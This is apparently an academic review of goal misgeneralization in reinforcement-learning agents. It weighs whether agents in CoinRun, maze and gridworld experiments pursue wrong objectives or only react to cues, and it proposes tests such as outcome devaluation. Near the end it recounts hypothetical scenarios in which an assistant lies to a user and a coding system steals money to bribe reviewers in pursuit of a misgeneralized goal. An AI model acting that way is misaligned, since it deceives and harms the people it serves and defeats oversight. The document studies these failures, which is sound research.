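Only one remedy requires targets inside the agent, and it applies to a different kind of agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that plan by proposing targets, and adds an estimator that judges whether and how the agent can reach each one. Rejecting bad targets should reduce both goal misgeneralization and capability failures. But these agents are designed to use targets, so the remedy's success would not be evidence that an ordinary PPO agent has any. It is also unclear whether the remedy would help in CoinRun. The wall at the end of the level is easy to reach, so an estimator that checked only reachability would accept the wall as a target.

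Training that does not separate the correlated features can leave the old preference in place. The maze agents that Brown and Young retrained on a new object often still favoured features of the old one. When the new mazes did not contain the old object, this preference did not reduce the agent's reward. Retraining an agent on the intended object may therefore hide a proxy goal without removing it, unless the agent also trains on levels where the proxy goal and the intended object are in different places.

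Changing the agent's observations had a similar effect in Cheese on a Dish. In the main experiments, the network received the dish's position in six identical input grids and the cheese's position in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish only one grid, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding dish grids made the mouse much more likely to go to the dish, although the reward and the mazes stayed the same. Regret-based training performed about equally well in either case.

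One could describe this as a perceptual shortcut, in which the mouse followed whichever feature was easier to detect, or as a learned goal, in which the mouse came to pursue the dish because it was easier to detect. Separating the dish from the cheese during training corrects the behaviour under either description. Likewise, an agent that collects moved coins after such training may have changed its goal or its reactions, and its score would be the same in both cases.

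## Does heading for a cue make the cue an objective?

A remedy can work on a wrong goal and on a bad reaction alike, so its success does not settle whether the dish or the gem was ever the agent's objective. The argument that it was has four premises:

1. In new levels, the agent reaches the cue by routes it has not practised.
2. It gets past the obstacles on the way.
3. "It seeks the cue" predicts its behaviour better than any list of reactions does.
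4. If seeking something is the best prediction of what an agent does, that thing is its objective.

The conclusion is that the cue is the agent's objective. Experiments can check the first three premises. The fourth is about what "objective" means, so two researchers could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about that premise.

### Varied routes and obstacles

In CoinRun, varied routes are weak evidence of pursuit, because an agent that just pressed right and jumped at obstacles would produce them too. They are better evidence when the agent has to move away from the cue to reach it, as often happens in a maze. If a yellow gem is just behind a wall, an agent that only stepped towards yellow would get stuck against the wall. The maze agents that reached gems and crosses in new layouts therefore satisfy the first premise better than the CoinRun agent does. Some doubt remains,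 because an agent that followed the left-hand wall until it came across something yellow would also make detours.

The second premise shows that the agent is skilled, but the skill may be unrelated to the cue. Pits kill the CoinRun agent wherever it is heading, so training would teach it to jump over them under almost any goal. An agent that crossed a pit to reach a gem on the far side, but did not cross the same pit when the gem was on the near side, would be stronger evidence that the cue is an objective. The CoinRun and maze studies do not report this comparison.

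An agent can also have an objective without satisfying either premise. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user, Alice. It multiplies a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night by three learned numbers, adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. Alice's true numbers are −1, −5 and −3, but her past bookings also fit 1, −5 and 2, and the assistant learns those instead. Suppose one non-stop flight leaves during the day and has a cost of 4, and another flies at night and has a cost of 8. The flights score −4 and −11 with Alice's numbers but 4 and 10 with the assistant's, so it books the night flight, which she would like less. The assistant has an objective because it maximizes a written formula, but it follows no route and meets no obstacles.

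### Every policy is best for some reward

The third premise faces a well-known objection. For any policy π that always takes the same action a in a given state s, one can write down a reward that the policy maximizes:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

By this standard, an agent that presses one button forever is perfectly pursuing the goal of pressing that button. Saying that an agent seeks something would then be compatible with any behavior.

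The usual reply is to require a simple reward, or a non-trivial task that the agent performs nearly as well as possible. In a hypothetical maze with 200 open squares and four possible moves, listing the move for every square takes 400 bits. Listing them for 1,000 such mazes takes 400,000 bits. The goal "go to the gem" and one general method for finding routes specify the moves in all 1,000 mazes. The artificial reward above is as long as the list of moves it came from, so it explains no more than the list does.

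This reply deals with the artificial reward but not with short reaction rules like the one that fits the CoinRun agent's behavior, so the third premise is undecided for that agent. The premise is more secure for agents that find objects in mazes, because a list of reactions would have to cover many kinds of junction.

Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and not on its history, can also be too limited to express an aim. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses a 2021 theorem by Abel and other colleagues. According to the theorem, in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is a way to divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no Markov reward scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

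Failing to find an agent's aim by searching through Markov rewards does not prove that the agent has none. Suppose an agent passes two junctions, and its designers want it to take the same turn at both. At the second junction, a left turn must earn more than a right turn if the agent went left at the first, and less if it went right. No reward for the second turn can do both if it ignores the first. An agent that had learned to be consistent in this way would have an aim that the search could not find.

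### Aims with no destination and no representation

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" broadly enough to include "move right", which has no end state. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for a state to be achieved, such as a position or a view, so their definition would exclude "move right".

This is mostly a disagreement about words, but there is a real difference between pursuing an objective and following a habit. At a river, a traveller who wants to get as far west as possible will walk east for an hour to reach a bridge, while someone who walks west only out of habit will stop. A CoinRun level could test for this difference by requiring the agent to go a long way left before it can go right, though the agent would need enough memory or a wide enough view to plan the detour. The CoinRun studies do not report such a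 test.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests simpler changes, such as starting the agent away from the left edge or ending the level away from the right edge. These changes would show whether the agent is heading for the end of the level or just travelling right, but not whether travelling right is an aim or a habit.

Another objection is that a network that reacts to one image at a time may contain nothing that represents a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require a representation, which is a fair answer if the question is whether the behaviour fits the definition. It will not persuade someone who thinks an objective has to be something in the agent that produces the behaviour, because they reject the fourth premise.

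Abel and Ho are closer to the second view. They treat goals as representations that guide rational action and combine with other goals and with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Abel and Ho do not offer these properties as strict requirements, but the CoinRun agent seems to lack them. If it learned the coin's position during a level, that information would not combine with "move right" to change its route, and Langosco and colleagues' agent could not remember it anyway.

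Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking for goals inside the system. They cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, with no apparent need for a separate representation of the goal. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned.

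Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is weak evidence about game agents. Their networks only sorted data points, so they had no destination to represent. Networks can also store the same function in very different arrangements of weights, and Mini and colleagues located the cheese by examining their maze agent's activity, not its weights.

### Wanting the line and taking the gem for one

Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. Taken literally, this describes an agent with the right goal but poor perception. Someone who leaves a party with a stranger's coat because it looks like their own was still trying to take their own coat. The maze agent that goes to the yellow gem may likewise be looking for a line and mistaking the gem for one.

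Under both readings, the agent would choose the gem over the red line. Telling them apart requires independent evidence of what the agent perceives. In the coat example, that evidence comes later, when the person notices the mistake and returns the coat. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, the test episode ended when the agent touched either object, so no agent could leave the gem and go on to the line.

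The tests with other colours supply some of the missing evidence. The agents that chose the gem over a red line, but chose a green line over the gem, had probably not detected the red line, so their failure looks mostly perceptual. Failures also look mostly perceptual in the levels of the original experiment where shrinking the image had erased the line.

Other agents chose the gem over both lines. Either they could detect one of the test lines but did not go to it, or they responded only to red and green together, as in yellow.

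The second possibility shows how hard it is to distinguish a fault of perception from a wrong aim. An agent that responds only to red and green together is blind to red lines and goes only to yellow things, so either description seems to fit.

The difficulty is deciding what the agent was looking for. Two simple rules for deciding this are not much use for sorting failures, because each puts all failures in a single category. If the agent's training history decides, the agent was always looking for the object that brought reward. Every later failure is then a mistake about where that object is, and no agent can ever learn a wrong goal. If the agent was instead looking for whatever it responds to, it can't mistake anything else for its target, so every failure is a wrong goal.

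Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They hold that the mouse is still directed towards cheese, because its environment helps to define its goal. On the same view, the maze agent's goal was always the yellow line, and it mistook the gem for that line. But the agent's training history does not show whether that goal was a yellow line or any yellow object.

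A better approach may be to look for a second response in the agent that conflicts with its choice. Arghal and colleagues propose judging an agent's actions against its own internal beliefs as well as against the true layout. If researchers could read a map from the maze agent's network and it showed a line where the gem was, the agent would be competently pursuing a line based on a false belief. Mini and colleagues produced something like this artificially when they inserted a false cheese position and the mouse went there. Neither maze study that used the gem looked inside the network for such a belief.

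Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments seems to show both errors. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up one key. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally, it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the image.

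Collecting useless keys looks like a wrong aim, since the keys were real and the agent got them. When the agent tried to reach the inventory, it seems to have made a perceptual error, mistaking pictures of keys it already had for keys in the maze. This error also supports the diagnosis of a wrong aim, because an agent that did not treat keys as targets would have little reason to keep moving towards the pictures.

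Misperception is a less plausible explanation in CoinRun, because there is no obvious object that the agent mistakes for the coin. The wall is the natural candidate, but the agent runs straight through it when it can. A weaker version is still possible, in which the agent's objective is the coin but it fails to recognize the one in front of it. It would then make sense for the agent to keep going right, where coins have always been. Researchers could test this by putting the coin and its wall together on the agent's left. If the agent recognizes coins only beside a wall, it should turn back.

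A designer might correct an agent that cannot see red lines by using clearer images or a wider range of colours, but these changes would not help with an agent that sees the line and goes to the gem anyway. Langosco and colleagues' division between capabilities and goals does not settle which kind of failure this is, because recognizing the rewarded object seems to belong to both.

### Shortcut rewards and shortcut policies

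Abdel Sadek and colleagues associate goal misgeneralization with shortcut reward functions and shortcut learning with shortcut policies. A reward function specifies what is worth reaching but not how to reach it, while a policy specifies what to do in each situation. For example, "Reach the top left corner" is a reward function, and the best policy for it differs from maze to maze. "Go up where possible, otherwise go left" is a single policy, which reaches the corner only if the walls allow it.

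A system that works out its actions from the reward can behave differently from one with a stored policy in situations that training didn't cover. Suppose someone locks a door on the agent's usual route to the corner, and the agent can open it with a lever that it has so far used only to get food. The first system would pull the lever, but the second would do so only if its training happened to generalize to this use of the lever.

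All the trained networks in these experiments store policies, including those whose behaviour fits a proxy reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that training favours simple goals, but clarifies in a footnote that this argument is really about policies, because the network's parameters encode policies. A simple goal usually has a simple policy, but more complicated policies can achieve it too.

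Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mostly careful to write that a policy behaves "as if" it were pursuing the proxy goal. In one caption they go further and write that the adversary moves the cheese until the agent "internalizes" the correct goal, but their results do not show that the agent internalizes it.

Their contrast is most useful for sorting failures by whether a single wrong reward can summarize the agent's behavior. Such a reward summarizes what the corner-seeking mouse does in thousands of mazes, but not what the agents did in the Frozen T-Maze, where they were lost once they slid onto the other path.

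### Changes that would separate the readings

When researchers change the cue, the route to it, or what the agent must give up to reach it, an agent that pursues the cue should behave differently from one that reacts to it. The table's predictions are rough because a varied enough set of reactions can look like pursuit in any single test.

| Change | If the agent pursues the cue | If it only reacts | Evidence so far |
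|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cue | goes to the new place, even if it must first turn away | goes to the old place, or steps towards the cue and gets stuck | maze agents find moved objects; the CoinRun wall has always been on the right |
| Remove the cue | searches for it or changes its behaviour | carries on, unless the cue was the trigger | with no wall to stop them, CoinRun agents keep running |
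| Block the usual route | finds another way at the first attempt | pushes against the block or repeats the old movement | no test that closes a familiar route partway through an episode |
| Make the cue costly | gives up when the cost is too high | pays any price | the mouse takes distant cheese less often; no test with added costs |
| Show cue and rewarded object together | chooses consistently, or collects both in a sensible order | goes to whichever draws the stronger response | tests with gems and cheese, most of which end at the first object |

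Removing the cue shows what the agent's behaviour depends on, but only the other tests show what goal the behaviour serves. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if a maze contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese. A mouse that wanders about in such a maze may therefore want cheese or want nothing.

The deterrent has to be something the agent can detect, so a penalty that appeared only in the reward would have no effect on a trained PPO policy. Researchers could place a saw or a monster, which a CoinRun-like agent has learned to avoid, in front of the gem, or make the gem much further away than the line. They could then measure how large a detour or risk the agent accepts. The mouse's weaker response to distant cheese may reflect a limit on how far it will go to reach the cheese, but it may also reflect a signal that fades with distance.

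Abel and Ho's discussion of how goals combine suggests a sharper version of the test with two objects. They imagine a rat with two goals. One is to get a large cheese straight ahead and a small one to the left, and the other is to get the same large cheese and a small one to the right. If the rat averages the routes for the two goals, it goes straight ahead and misses both small cheeses. If it combines the goals before choosing a route, it takes a longer path and collects all three cheeses.

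The same contrast applies to Mini and colleagues' mouse. If it had two goals and could combine them, instead of being drawn two ways at once, it should fetch the cheese and then go on to the upper right corner. Testing this would require letting the episode continue after the mouse reached the cheese.

Blocking the familiar movement partway would directly test whether the robot arms that reach for an object's old position are aiming for that position. An arm that was aiming for it should go around the obstruction.

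### What an animal does when the reward loses its value

Psychologists face the same problem with animals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Heyes and Dickinson's view that an animal's approach to food is not intentional in itself, and that only strict laboratory tests can show intention. The standard test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and afterwards gives the rat access to the lever but no food.

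A rat that presses the lever to get the food should now press less, while one that presses out of habit should continue, because the lever has not changed. *Predictive representations* (2024) recounts that rats tend to press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. The last phase has to take place without food, since otherwise the rat could learn from new experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

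Han and colleagues ran a version of this test on trained neural networks. Their simulated robot had a camera and started at the bottom of a T-shaped maze. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500, so the robot learned to go left. Its habitual system responded to the camera image, while its goal-directed system also received an image of the place to reach. The robot relied more on whichever system was less uncertain. To devalue the left exit, the researchers replaced the goal image of that exit with one of the right exit, then observed the first two trials.

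The experiment used 50 random seeds for each length of training. Robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched to the right exit significantly more often than before. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, the change was less clear, and many robots kept going left. Some set off towards the left exit and then turned round.

So the test works on trained agents and can give either result. But Han and colleagues built in a goal-directed system with its own input, and their devaluation changed that input directly. Their result is therefore not evidence that an ordinary PPO agent would also switch.

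It is not obvious how to devalue a coin for such an agent. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a procedure for agents in general. Researchers train identical copies of an agent, some briefly and some at length, then set the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase. Finally, they test the copies without feedback, so that the copies learn nothing during the test.

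For the yellow gem, this could mean taking an agent trained to collect gems, starting it right next to one so that it learns that touching gems no longer earns reward, and then testing it from across the maze. If it now avoided gems from far away, where it had not been retrained, this might suggest that it had been approaching them because of what happened when it reached them. But the extra training changes weights that the whole policy shares, so it could also weaken the agent's response to yellow generally. Giving a second copy of the agent the same training with a different object would help to rule this out.

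Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour alone to reveal little about whether an agent is acting from habit or pursuing a goal, because a simple task can be solved in many ways. Their decisive step is to silence the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then becomes sensitive to the outcome, habit was masking goal-directed control. This test requires a network whose habitual and goal-directed parts are separable, and Langosco and colleagues did not look for such a division in their experiments.

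### An agent that follows a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues' agent, which learned to follow a partner, comes close to such a test by accident. When a misleading partner led it round the coloured places in the wrong order, the agent could observe the penalties it received.

The agent scored far below the total of 0 or 1 that doing nothing or moving randomly would usually have earned. Its goal-directedness would therefore be negative on Everitt and colleagues' measure. For example, if random play earned 1, full use of the agent's abilities earned 20 and the agent itself earned −15, its goal-directedness would be (−15 − 1) / (20 − 1), or about −0.84.

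Everitt and colleagues call such a result "anti-goal-directedness", but the agent was not seeking penalties. The same behaviour scored well with a partner that knew the order.

The agent kept following its partner despite visible penalties, so it evidently was not following for the sake of reward. By the standard used for rats, following was a habit with respect to reward. It could still have been the agent's objective in its own right. Devaluation only tests an action against the particular outcome that has lost its value, so testing this possibility would require devaluing the partner's company itself.

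"Follow the partner" may also misdescribe what the agent learned. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent kept visiting the places in the order it had seen. An agent whose only goal was to be near its partner would have had no reason to do this. "Visit places in whatever order the partner demonstrates" is a better description, and Shah and colleagues' summary of the case lists the goal as imitating a demonstration.

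Misperception could again be the explanation, this time as a false belief. The agent may be aiming for the correct order and believe that its partner knows it, as every partner in training did. If so, it should drop that belief when the penalties begin, provided it can learn from penalties. Shah and colleagues list moving through the environment and imitating another agent among the agent's capabilities, but not working out the order for itself.

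Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. If the agent could find the order without a partner, its failure was one of disposition, as goal misgeneralization requires. If it could not, the failure was partly a missing ability. Testing the agent alone in a new world could show which was the case.

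The agent was also trained to predict where its partner was, using a signal separate from the reward. Following the partner earned no reward directly, but the network had to represent the partner's position whether or not that helped it score. This makes the case a less clear example than CoinRun of what reward alone produces.

### When competence makes things worse

The partner-following agent is also the main evidence that an agent does more damage by pursuing a wrong goal than by losing its skills. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and had little chance to run into penalties. When it kept its skills but followed a misleading partner, it collected penalties efficiently. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one does harm only by accident.

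Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, a simpler game, shows the same thing without a partner. An agent gets 1 point for each tree it cuts down and keeps learning as it plays. New trees appear faster when more are standing. Under the game's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 27% with eight trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

At first, the agent moved at random, seldom cut anything, and usually had all ten trees around it. As it got better at cutting, it destroyed the forest in most runs and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave enough trees standing. In versions where no tree could grow back on empty ground, the agent never recovered, though moving at random would have preserved the forest.

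Competence does not always make a wrong goal more harmful. In CoinRun, an agent that gets stuck earns nothing, while one that runs right still collects more than half of the moved coins by accident. CoinRun has no negative rewards, and nothing at the end of the level is worse than missing the coin. Competent pursuit of a proxy goal does more harm than incompetence only where the goal leads to bad outcomes that take skill to reach. In the partner experiment, the researchers chose the worst possible partner, so the size of the loss reflects their choice as well as the agent's behaviour. The phrase "only accidents" also understates the harm that can result when a system controlling a vehicle stops working at speed.

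The damage would be the same whether or not the cue is an objective. A tree-cutting reflex would have cleared the forest just as thoroughly. But the distinction matters when someone intervenes. Blocking the usual route should stop an agent that only reacts to the cue, while an agent that pursues the cue and can plan should look for another route. Past test results are also a better guide to a fixed reaction than to an agent that chooses new means when its situation changes.

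Shah and colleagues' more alarming scenarios depend on this second kind of agent. In one, an assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic misleads a user about vaccination so that she will keep going out. In another, a programming system that learned to get people to accept its code changes, rather than to write good ones, eventually steals money to bribe them. Shah and colleagues expected the second scenario to be quite implausible as written, but knew of no technical reason to rule it out. The first system lies and the second steals as a means to an end. A habit of booking restaurants could lead to unwanted bookings, but it would not lead the assistant to invent a false claim to defend them.

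### How far the game agents can be a guide

The game experiments do not show that any of their agents would do such things. Langosco and colleagues' runner has no memory and no known way of representing the people who watch it. Getting from the runner to the programming system requires adding knowledge of the world, planning and an objective that guides the plans. The CoinRun results support only the claim that an agent trained with a correct reward can end up skilled but misdirected.

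These examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of theirs to show it, and Langosco and colleagues built levels in which two features always went together. Shah and colleagues found two of their five main cases, the partner-following agent and a language model that gave advice on shoplifting, without designing them. They are unsure that the language model counts as goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred harmful advice to a refusal. To estimate how often goal misgeneralization happens, Shah and colleagues suggest taking the features that never varied in training, changing them one at a time, and counting how many changes lead to a wrong goal.

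Game agents are easier to interpret than larger systems in one respect. A CoinRun agent wasn't trained on text about people who pursue goals, so it can't be imitating a description of one. Schulz and Scheuber argue that a language model's behaviour may simply be what its training text would lead one to expect. They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had tested for this explanation in a model trained on text.

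The tests proposed here have the same problem. Published text describes how habitual and goal-directed people behave when a reward loses its value, so a language model could reproduce either pattern without having the corresponding process. Schulz and Scheuber therefore put more weight on changes made inside the network while its input stays the same, because the input text cannot explain a difference between the two runs.
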